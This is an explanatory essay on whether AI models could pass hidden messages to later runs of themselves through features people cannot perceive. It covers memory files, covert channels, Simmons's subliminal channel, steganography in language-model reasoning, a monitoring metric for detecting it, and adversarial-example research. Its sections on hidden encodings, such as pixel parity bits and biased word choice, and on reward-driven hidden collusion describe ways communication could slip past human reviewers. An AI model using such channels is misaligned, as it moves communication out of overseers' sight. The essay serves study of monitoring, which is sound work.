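# Can models pass information to themselves through features humans cannot perceive?

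## What would count as a model passing itself a hidden message?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs suit a task. Image classifiers, image generators and language models are all neural networks. They respond to features, which are measurable properties of their inputs. Some features that affect their outputs mean nothing to people, such as a change in pixel brightness too slight to see or the particular numbers in an arbitrary list. Researchers have documented this in image classifiers for more than a decade, and in language models more recently.

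The outputs of these models now often serve as inputs to further runs of the same models, so one run might leave information for another in a form that people looking at the output would miss. This matters because people supervise AI systems largely by reading what the systems write. A classifier's sensitivity to faint patterns does not show that any model has ever used such patterns to send a message, and information passed on by accident does not count as a message.

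### A notes file and a photograph

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, provides an everyday example. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, but the underlying model, Claude, "saves notes for itself as it works," according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. These notes can include build commands, debugging insights, and a user's preferences. Note-taking is on by default, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes into every new session.

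Developers who build their own applications on Claude can add something similar. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model writes in one conversation and reads in the next. The interface adds a standing instruction to check the directory first and record progress along the way, because the model might lose its working context at any moment. The command for viewing a file also displays images. Suppose one session retouches a product photograph and saves it in that directory, and a later session opens it.

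A person who checks the directory finds a list of commands and a photograph. The tool is meant to pass information to the next session, and the person can read the text of the notes. It is unclear whether the order of the commands, the choice of words or the last digits of the pixel values could also carry information that the next session picks up and the person misses.

### Calls, instances and carriers

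A call is one run of a model on one input. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to reach Claude is stateless by default, and the application sends the full conversation history with each request. The fifth reply in a chat therefore comes from a fifth call, whose input includes the first four replies as text. The application can also write some of those replies itself, so the history alone does not prove who wrote them.

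A call's context is everything the model can use during that call: instructions, conversation, documents, images, and its own reply so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a "working memory", distinct from the model's training data. For recent Claude models, the context holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and one request can include up to 600 images.

An instance is one running copy of a model, and a provider can run many at once on identical weights. These instances share whatever training put into the weights but have different contexts. If one has seen a password and another has not, the second can't get it from the shared weights, so something has to carry it between them. The carrier is the image, text or dataset that holds the information, the sender is the call or instance that produces the carrier, and the receiver is the call or instance that later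 takes it in.

The receiver may read the carrier as input. This leaves its weights unchanged, so the effect ends with the call unless the receiver writes something itself. Or a developer may train the receiver on the carrier, which changes its weights and can affect every later call. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, happens through training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it works most consistently when the student and teacher derive from the same model.

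In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) steered language models' answers by combining many weak, irrelevant-looking cues in a prompt, such as the choice of paraphrase for each sentence in a story. They call the effect an in-context analogue of subliminal learning because small influences add up in both cases. Evidence about training still can't substitute for evidence about reading. A notes file affects the next session immediately, whereas training requires someone to collect the outputs and run the process.

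### Faint, meaningless or spread too thin

People can miss a feature because it is too faint. A digital colour image typically stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers who study small image changes limit how much any one of these numbers may change, and they call this limit the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Under a budget of 8 out of 255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3 percent of the range. In symbols, if x_i is an original value and x′_i the altered one, then |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i.

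An image can hold many such small changes. One of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose the sender encodes one bit in each value by making it odd or even, which changes it by at most one level and uses only a fraction of the budget. The image could then hold nearly 19 kilobytes, enough for about three thousand words of English. This is the image's capacity under this scheme, and how much a model could write into it or read out of it is a separate question.

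People can see other patterns without being able to interpret them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the sequence "845, 778, 982" as an example of the material in subliminal-learning experiments. A person can read the sequence but couldn't tell from the numbers that follow whether the model that wrote them had been told to be obsessed with cats.

A pattern may also exist only across many items. Suppose a sender normally writes "start" and "begin" equally often, but writes "start" 60 percent of the time when it has a certain fact in its context. Six uses of "start" in ten notes would be unremarkable. In a thousand notes, the expected 600 is more than six standard deviations above the usual 500, so anybody who counted would see the difference, but hardly anybody would think to count.

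Papers on this subject often don't distinguish these cases. Many concern non-robust features, which help a network predict the right answer but can be reversed by a very small change to the input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, described them as "incomprehensible to humans", while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses both "human-imperceptible" and "meaningless to humans". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) is more careful and offers two possible explanations. Human eyes may not be sharp enough to see the features, or human minds may be unable to grasp a pattern that extends over the whole image.

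This difference matters in practice for a supervisor. Increasing the contrast can expose a faint pattern in an image, but it doesn't help a reader who can see a list of numbers and doesn't know the code. A reviewer who checks notes one at a time will probably never catch a slight bias in word choice.

### What a channel needs

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot leak the data to the program's owner. The first requirement is that the program be memoryless, unable to preserve information within itself "from one call to another". A stateless model comes close to meeting that condition, but giving it a notes file lets it keep information between calls.

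Lampson also described subtler leaks. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, because the program's owner must get a copy. It could also vary its load on the machine, and a second program could read the signal by watching the machine's performance. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and reserved the name "covert channels" for paths like the machine's load, which nobody intended for information transfer at all. For models, it makes sense to use the term more broadly, for any path that carries information nobody meant it to carry. Claude's notes file is then an open channel for its text, but it could also be a covert channel if the order of its lines carried information nobody intended.

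*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) sets out minimum criteria for one family of covert channels. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource. The sender must be able to change that attribute, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. Something must also start the exchange and keep its steps in order. For models, this means a carrier, a sender that can vary it, and a receiver whose behaviour responds to the variation. Sequencing is easy with a notes file, because the software loads the notes when a session begins. A shared code, in which a given variation stands for the same thing at both ends, matters more than sequencing.

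Kemmerer added that no channel exists if a process can sense only the changes it made itself. Two calls with the same weights but different contexts count as separate parties here, since one can hold information that the other lacks, so this condition does not rule out a model passing information to itself.

A clean example of a shared code comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 posed the problem of two prisoners. They may exchange messages only if the warden can read them, and they need to plan an escape without the warden's noticing. The practical background was the verification of a nuclear test ban, where the party that hosts the communication channel wants to check that a transmission contains the agreed message and nothing more. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how a single extra bit could get past such a check:

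1. The sender holds two secret encryption keys. Each turns the same message into a different cipher, and the host's decryption key turns either cipher back into the correct message.
2. To signal 0 the sender encrypts with one key, and to signal 1 with the other.
3. The host decrypts the cipher, finds exactly the message that it expected, and lets it through.
4. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, decrypts the message too, encrypts it again with each key, and sees which result matches the cipher that arrived.

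A model that passes itself a hidden message is using steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking carrier so that others do not notice it. Ordinary encryption hides a message's contents but not its existence. For example, when a conversation grows long, OpenAI's API can condense the earlier parts into an encrypted item that carries the model's state into the next run. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", but the channel is not covert because its purpose is documented.

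Simmons's correspondents had to agree on their keys beforehand. Two instances of one model might not have to, since their shared weights could replace the agreement. If an association in those weights makes one instance write "start" when its context contains a certain fact, the same association might bias another instance towards that fact when it reads "start". Only experiments can settle whether weights provide a usable code in this way, because writing and reading are different operations, and a network that responds to a pattern may be unable to produce it.

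The code need not be reliable. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding can get information through a noisy channel if the sender has any effect on it at all, though noise slows the transmission. If the receiver misreads 40 percent of yes-or-no signals at random, standard information theory gives a capacity of 1 − H(0.4) bits per signal, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 0.03 bits, so sending one bit dependably takes around 35 signals. A long notes file contains enough choices of wording to carry a bit this way, but not enough to carry much of a conversation.

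### Leakage and messages

Odd-looking text is poor evidence that a channel is in use. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, show strange word choices from the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, which could be an attempt at a code or a harmless quirk, and they note that hidden content can look entirely normal. They propose to examine what the text does for its readers. An auditor gives it to the receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted reader of comparable ability that does not know the code, and measures how much each gains from it on some task. The steganographic gap is the difference:

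gap = (receiver's score with the text − without it) − (sentinel's score with the text − without it)

Suppose a note raises the share of tests passed from 40 to 70 percent for the receiver and from 40 to 45 percent for the sentinel. The gap is then 25 percentage points. Finding a sentinel is difficult when the sender and receiver are instances of the same model, because if the code lies in the weights, every copy has it. The sentinel must then be a different model, and part of the gap may only reflect how well each model uses the note's open content.

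Anwar and colleagues count any text with a positive gap as steganographic for the readers and task in question. Such a gap can show that information reached one reader and not the other, but not why the information was there. Suppose a model handles an angry complaint in one call and writes its notes in shorter sentences than usual. In the next call, it reads those notes and answers a new customer more curtly. This is leakage, because something about the complaint has passed between the calls although nobody intended it to.

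A message also requires the sender to have a reason, which is to vary the carrier because of the effect on the receiver. In Simmons's story the reason is the escape. If training punishes some kinds of reasoning that would help with the task, a language model's reason could be to avoid the penalty. The model doesn't need a conscious plan, since training can favour a hidden signal simply because outputs that contain it earn more reward. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025) reports that badly specified rewards led language models into hidden collusion that nobody had intended. In an earlier case, CycleGAN, a much simpler system that translates images, hid details of a picture for its own later use.

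An experimenter can try to separate the two by changing what the sender gains. In the complaint example, the short sentences should appear whether or not another call will read the notes. A signal that training produced for the receiver's benefit should weaken if training continues without that benefit. A signal that a model plans within a single call should depend on whether the model expects a reader who can use it.

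## Do networks rely on patterns that people cannot see?

A model can receive a hidden message only if it responds to patterns that people miss. The oldest evidence that neural networks do this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may confidently label it a dog after each pixel changes by a few brightness levels. A person comparing the two photographs will usually see no difference.

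Random changes of this size rarely have that effect, so an attacker has to search for the right ones. The search has a simple mathematical form:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(C(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image, y its correct label, C the network and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The condition on the right keeps the change to each pixel value within the perturbation budget. A common method, projected gradient descent, works in small steps. At each step it calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves all the values a little in those directions, and reduces any change that exceeds the budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, t, minimises the loss for t instead.

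Before 2019, many researchers regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the large number of dimensions in an image or by chance fluctuations in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the small changes used to make these examples alter patterns that really help identify objects but that people don't use.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. E stands for the average over all images and their labels.

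- **Useful feature:** E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero. On average, the feature's value has the same sign as the correct label, and ρ measures how strongly the two go together.
- **Robustly useful feature:** E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero. The feature still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.
- **Useful non-robust feature:** the feature is useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but it is not robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. It helps on ordinary images, and an attacker can cancel or reverse that help.

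A feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80 percent of images has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the small changes allowed can spoil the match in only 10 percent of all images, the feature still matches in 70 percent, so its worst-case score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and it counts as robust. If those changes can set the feature to the wrong value in every image, its worst-case score is −1 and it is non-robust.

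These formulas do not refer to human perception. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the image the researchers allow, and they usually choose changes that people would overlook. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because any useful feature, whether a visible tail or a faint texture, helps lower the loss on the training images.

### How ten thousand weak hints add up

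Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used an artificial problem to show how fragile features can be informative. Each case belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class in, say, 95 percent of cases. There are also d weak features, each of which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of +η in one class and −η in the other.

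Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature is then almost useless, because its sign matches the class only 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging many weak features reduces the random variation but keeps the shift. The average of 100 has the right sign in 62 percent of cases, and the average of 1,000 in 83 percent. With all 10,000, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The shift of 0.03 is three times that, so the sign is right about 99.9 percent of the time, much more often than the strong feature's.

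Now suppose an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average shift goes from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that relies on the average is wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. Each weak feature has moved by at most 6 percent of its ordinary standard deviation. A change of 0.06 can't reverse the strong feature, which would have to move from +1 to −1.

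Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their problem. If the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time, a classifier that gets a fraction e of ordinary cases wrong can get at most a fraction 19e of attacked cases right. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore reach at most 19 percent under attack.

The same arithmetic makes a slight preference for "start" over "begin" detectable across a thousand notes. The exact figures don't apply to photographs, because real pixels are not independent. But on images of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while an adversarially trained one ignored them.

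### Training on labels that look wrong

Photographs do not come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues needed an indirect way to separate robust from non-robust ones. They began by making a "robustified" training set, which was meant to contain only robust features:

1. They took a network that had already gone through adversarial training, and recorded the activity in its next-to-last layer for each training image. That activity served as a list of the features the robust network used.
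2. For each image, they picked an unrelated starting picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in the robust network.
3. They gave the adjusted picture the original image's label and trained a new network on the results in the ordinary way.

The new network classified ordinary test photographs well and withstood many attacks, although it had not been trained on attacks. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The resulting network was also accurate on ordinary photographs but had almost no resistance to attack. The training method was the same both times, so the method alone can't explain why networks are vulnerable, and the features in the training data must matter too. Networks of other designs gave the same results, which counts against the idea that the adjusted pictures merely encoded the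 weights of the network used to make them.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to recognise objects. They took a training image, say of a ship, and chose a wrong class for it, say "cat". They altered the image slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then changed its label to "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

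In one version, they chose each image's new label at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as relabeling every ship as a cat. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The restricted version groups ImageNet's many categories into a few broad ones.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
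|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10, so with a score of 63.3 percent, the alterations can't have been only quirks of the network that guided them. A new network couldn't have learned anything about unaltered photographs from such quirks. It couldn't have learned much from the visible objects either, because a picture of a ship was no more likely to have the label "ship" than any other label.

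The alteration that pushes a ship towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something visibly catlike, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such traces could account for a little of the accuracy. The results under the fixed rule largely exclude this explanation. The ship is far plainer than any trace of a cat, and under that rule it perfectly predicts the new label. A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore call real ships cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The score of 43.7 percent means that the network learned the faint patterns even though an obvious and completely reliable visible cue was available. The drop from 63.3 percent suggests that the visible cue sometimes misled it.

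The relabelled images also carried what one network had learned about cats and ships to another network, even though a person would see only labelling errors in them. However, the researchers' search procedure altered the images, not the first network itself. The procedure used that network's weights as a guide, and the second network had to train on tens of thousands of examples to benefit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks can learn from such patterns and that information can pass through them, but not that a network would produce them by itself.

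*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images, with a budget of 4 out of 255. Networks trained only on non-robust features beat guessing on all five. They reached 59 percent accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11 percent, and 82 percent on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing gives 50 percent.

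The researchers also measured how much accuracy networks lose when adversarial training discourages them from using these features. On the tissue images, accuracy fell from 88.6 to 76.1 percent. But when the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar distortions, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8 percent and the ordinary one 24.9 percent. The faint patterns are informative as long as new images resemble the training images, but distortion destroys many of them. All the images were 32 pixels square, and Mouton and colleagues tested a single type of network, so the size of these effects in larger systems is unknown.

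### Why an attack on one network often fools another

An adversarial example computed on one network can often fool another, even one with a different design that was trained on other images. Researchers call this transfer. It is expected if the attack works by changing predictive patterns in the data, because networks that learn from similar data are likely to learn the same patterns. If each network's weaknesses were unrelated to the others', transfer would be a strange coincidence. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, every accurate classifier must rely on the weak features, so shifting those features fools them all.

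Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. They altered images to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, relabelled them by the fixed rule, and trained a network of each design on the result. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones whose normally trained networks were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, and some might be more sensitive to small changes of every kind. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and found, as the explanation predicts, that a network couldn't learn to classify from them.

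Two separately trained networks can respond to the same faint patterns because they learned from similar data. This transfer means a sender and receiver might share a code without having identical weights. A monitoring network of a different design might also be able to detect the signal.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. For copies of one model, the bugs could matter as much as the features, because every copy would respond to a pattern that exploits their shared weights, even though other networks would not.

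### Images that nobody has altered

All these experiments started from patterns that an attacker engineered, and such patterns might play no part in ordinary use. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for the effects of non-robust features in unaltered photographs. It identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features already in the images.

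Other researchers have trained networks to extract facts that people struggle to find in images. These studies allow a direct comparison between networks and people, but they can't show that the features are non-robust because they don't test whether a small change to an image would reverse the pattern.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether a network could identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. The collections were YFCC, which consists of photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, both gathered from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. It classified each image separately, so it couldn't compare statistics across a batch. Even a network with about 7,000 adjustable numbers reached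 72.4 percent.

To check whether the collections differed only in technical traces, such as the strength of image compression, Liu and He retrained and retested the network on images that they had blurred, shrunk, recoloured or covered in noise. Accuracy fell but stayed between 68 and 81 percent, so compression traces can't have been the main cue. They also split one collection at random into three fake "datasets". When these sets were small, a network could memorise which image belonged to which set, but it did no better than guessing on new images. The real collections must therefore differ in some general way.

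For the human comparison, 20 machine learning researchers volunteered to sort 100 images each. They had no time limit and could browse the labelled training images freely. They averaged 45.4 percent, and only two scored above 50 percent. Those with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. The comparison was uneven, since nobody can study three million pictures, but it shows how little people notice even when they have plenty of time to look.

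People can probably see most of the differences between the collections. The volunteers mentioned white backgrounds in DataComp and people and scenery in YFCC, and they were partly right. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that YFCC's reliance on Flickr had probably skewed it towards outdoor scenes and human interactions. DataComp pictures tend to show fewer kinds of object, and the web collections contain more digital graphics. These clues are visible, but there are many of them, and it is hard to know how much each should count.

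Liu and He took a network that had learned from ImageNet without any labels, kept its weights fixed, and trained only one simple layer on top to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 76.2 percent of the time, so most of the information was already present in a network that had never been trained to tell these collections apart.

### Sex from the back of the eye

Doctors had studied photographs of the retina for well over a century without noticing that they reveal a patient's sex. Then a group led by Ryan Poplin trained a network on nearly 1.8 million of these images and reported that it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen woman's image a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

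*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93 for a network trained on about 174,000 images with an automated tool that required no programming. The network was right on 86.5 percent of test images from the British research project that supplied the training images, and on 78.6 percent of 252 images from an eye hospital, where many patients had diseased retinas. It was also right on 77 percent of images that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 in a more varied group of patients, so the signal is real but its strength depends on who is photographed.

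Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues gave people the same task in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. Before any instruction, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without expertise. The researchers then used a network to find candidate differences between male and female retinas and taught these to the ophthalmologists, who improved markedly. This suggests that people could see at least some of the pattern once they knew where to look.

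Later work has not fully explained what the networks respond to. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched male and female patients for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of eye disease. This ruled out several easy cues, but their networks still reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 after training on only about 2,000 images. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the specific features behind such predictions remain hard to identify, even with heat maps that show which areas influence a network most.

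### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. The networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when tested on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training images. On mammograms, the AUC was lower, at 0.81, but still well above chance.

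The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, far below the scores of the networks given the images. The researchers also could not trace the information to any one part of an image, and a ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. When they filtered out everything except fine detail, the networks still performed well on pictures that the radiologists in the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

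The evidence about human ability is weaker here than in the retina study, because Gichoya and colleagues did not test any human readers. They relied on the common belief among radiologists that the task is close to impossible. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) also states that radiologists can sometimes infer a patient's sex and rough age from a chest X-ray, but not race.

More recent work disputes the source of the signal. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive the predictions. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a great deal. They also cite a study that predicted race from only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. If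 so, the pattern that networks detect and radiologists miss may come from how hospitals image different patients, as well as from any differences in their bodies.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks use this information when they perform another task. Gichoya and colleagues point to earlier findings that diagnostic systems perform worse for some racial groups, and argue that the systems appear to use their ability to recognise race. Sutariya and Petersen reply that a network that can learn a pattern doesn't necessarily use it, and that the disparities tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

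Their own experiment supports this caution. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze its weights, and added a new layer to predict race from the features the network had already learned. The new layer's AUC was only 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital system. In earlier work they cite, diagnostic networks contained about as much racial information as a network trained only on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose disease had apparently added little reliance on race.

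## Are these patterns truly predictive, and truly invisible to people?

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use faint patterns that really help to identify objects and that people can't see. Other researchers soon tested both claims. Whether a pattern predicts anything affects which networks could share it as a code for hidden messages. If people can see the pattern even dimly, a human reviewer has some chance of catching it.

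### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

An ordinary attack changes an image in whatever way pushes the network hardest towards a wrong answer, and some of those changes may be informative. A dog that an attacker pushes towards "plane" might turn slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, devised an attack that tries to leave such hints out. He trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and then ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. For each image, he searched for the change δ that minimises

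L(C(x + δ), t) + the average of L(Cᵢ(x + δ), y) over the ten other networks

Here C is the network under attack, t is the wrong class and y is the correct class. The first term falls as C's prediction moves towards t. The second term rises if the other networks' predictions move away from y, so the search favours changes that affect only C. The table shows the results for a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255.

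| Measure | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on relabelled images, judged by correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the same network, judged by shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows come from Nakkiran's repeat of Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-rule experiment, in which he shifted every label one place along the list of classes. The network trained on images altered by his own attack was right only 2.5 percent of the time, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing. It had learned the visible objects under the wrong names, as a person would, and had learned almost nothing from the altered pixels.

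Even with the ordinary attack, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the faint patterns. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, the network followed the faint patterns slightly more often, 33.2 percent of the time versus 27.3 percent for the visible objects. How often a network follows the faint patterns evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

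Nakkiran also built a problem that he considered free of non-robust features. Each image was all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule can separate the two classes even after very large changes to the pixels. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes of just 0.01 could then change its prediction for almost any test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the labels.

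Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They had meant only that many adversarial examples use predictive features, not that all do, so fixing a network's bugs would not make it safe from attack. They also counted Nakkiran's results as further support for their account of why attacks transfer.

The proportion of the two kinds depends on how much the attack is allowed to change the image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compares an attacked network with four others that differ only in their random starting weights, and measures how far each altered image shifts the others' answers. An image that barely shifts them counts as an adversarial bug. When only very small changes were allowed, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs. When larger changes were allowed, most attacks used features that the other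 networks shared. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95 percent of the time, while those designed not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct label in about 86 percent of cases.

### Visible hints in the relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that visible traces in the altered images might account for a little of the accuracy. To measure how much, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, took ten robust features from a simple classifier that withstood small changes to images. Goh then trained a new classifier on the images with random labels, using only those features. It scored 23.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 63.3 percent for Ilyas and colleagues' full network. (Goh compares it with 88 percent, which appears to be Ilyas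 and colleagues' figure for ImageNet.) Guessing scores 10 percent, so robust features can account for about a quarter of the full network's improvement over guessing. The true share may be larger, because Goh's classifier could combine the features only in the simplest way.

Under the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which one visible feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them until the attack creates a weak link by shifting it 0.1 towards each new label. If a fixed rule labels every dog "cat", the attack moves the feature from −1 to −0.9, which still strongly indicates "dog".

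The fixed-rule result also answers an objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because anyone can take a robust feature and add a term that is zero on every real image but changes sharply when the image is altered slightly. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, although the added term predicts nothing. Goh described similar mixtures in a second comment. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the added term, so a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on ordinary photographs, which did not happen in their experiment.

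Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the relabelled images might copy the first network into the second. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works between networks of different designs, so it must pass on features rather than weights. They also welcomed a finding by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer that networks can learn to classify from only the finest detail in images. This finding is evidence, separate from adversarial attacks, that images contain useful patterns that mean nothing to people.

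Nakkiran also inferred that, if altered images with shifted labels teach a network the correct classes, then by symmetry altered images with correct labels should teach it shifted ones. Ilyas and colleagues' figures imply that a network trained on such a dataset would give the shifted label to 43.7 percent of new photographs, for example by labeling cats as birds. A person who checked the dataset would see ordinary pictures with correct labels.

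### Other ways of training

All these networks learned from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* asks whether the same patterns help networks that learn without labels, and compares four methods:

- **Supervised learning** trains a network to give the correct label.
- **Contrastive learning** trains it to respond alike to differently cropped or recoloured versions of one image.
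- **Masked image modelling** trains it to fill in missing patches.
- **Diffusion** trains it to remove noise from a picture.

The researchers extracted robust and non-robust features from supervised networks and made a dataset of each. They trained a network on each dataset by each method, then froze it and added one simple layer to classify the images. They measured relative usefulness, which is the accuracy a network reaches after learning from the extracted features divided by the accuracy it reaches after learning from the original images. A score of 1 would mean that the extracted features were as useful as the original images.

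On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the paper reports worst-case scores of 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust features. However, its table lists a lower score for non-robust features, 0.074 under contrastive learning. The same features scored 0.645 under supervised learning.

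Non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to other learning methods. New networks trained on these features by the contrastive method reached 60 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 percent under supervised learning and 10 to 14 percent under the other two methods. Similarly, an adversarial example made for one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks of other designs, but rarely fooled a network trained by another method.

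The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, and compares them to a meaningless pattern planted in the training images to trigger a chosen label. That conclusion rests on a stricter test than whether the patterns predict real classes, and the fixed-rule experiment remains good evidence that they do. Training without labels may do little to make a network keep faint patterns that separate one class from another. The result also suggests that fewer networks could exchange hidden messages, because two networks trained by different methods may not share a code even if their designs match.

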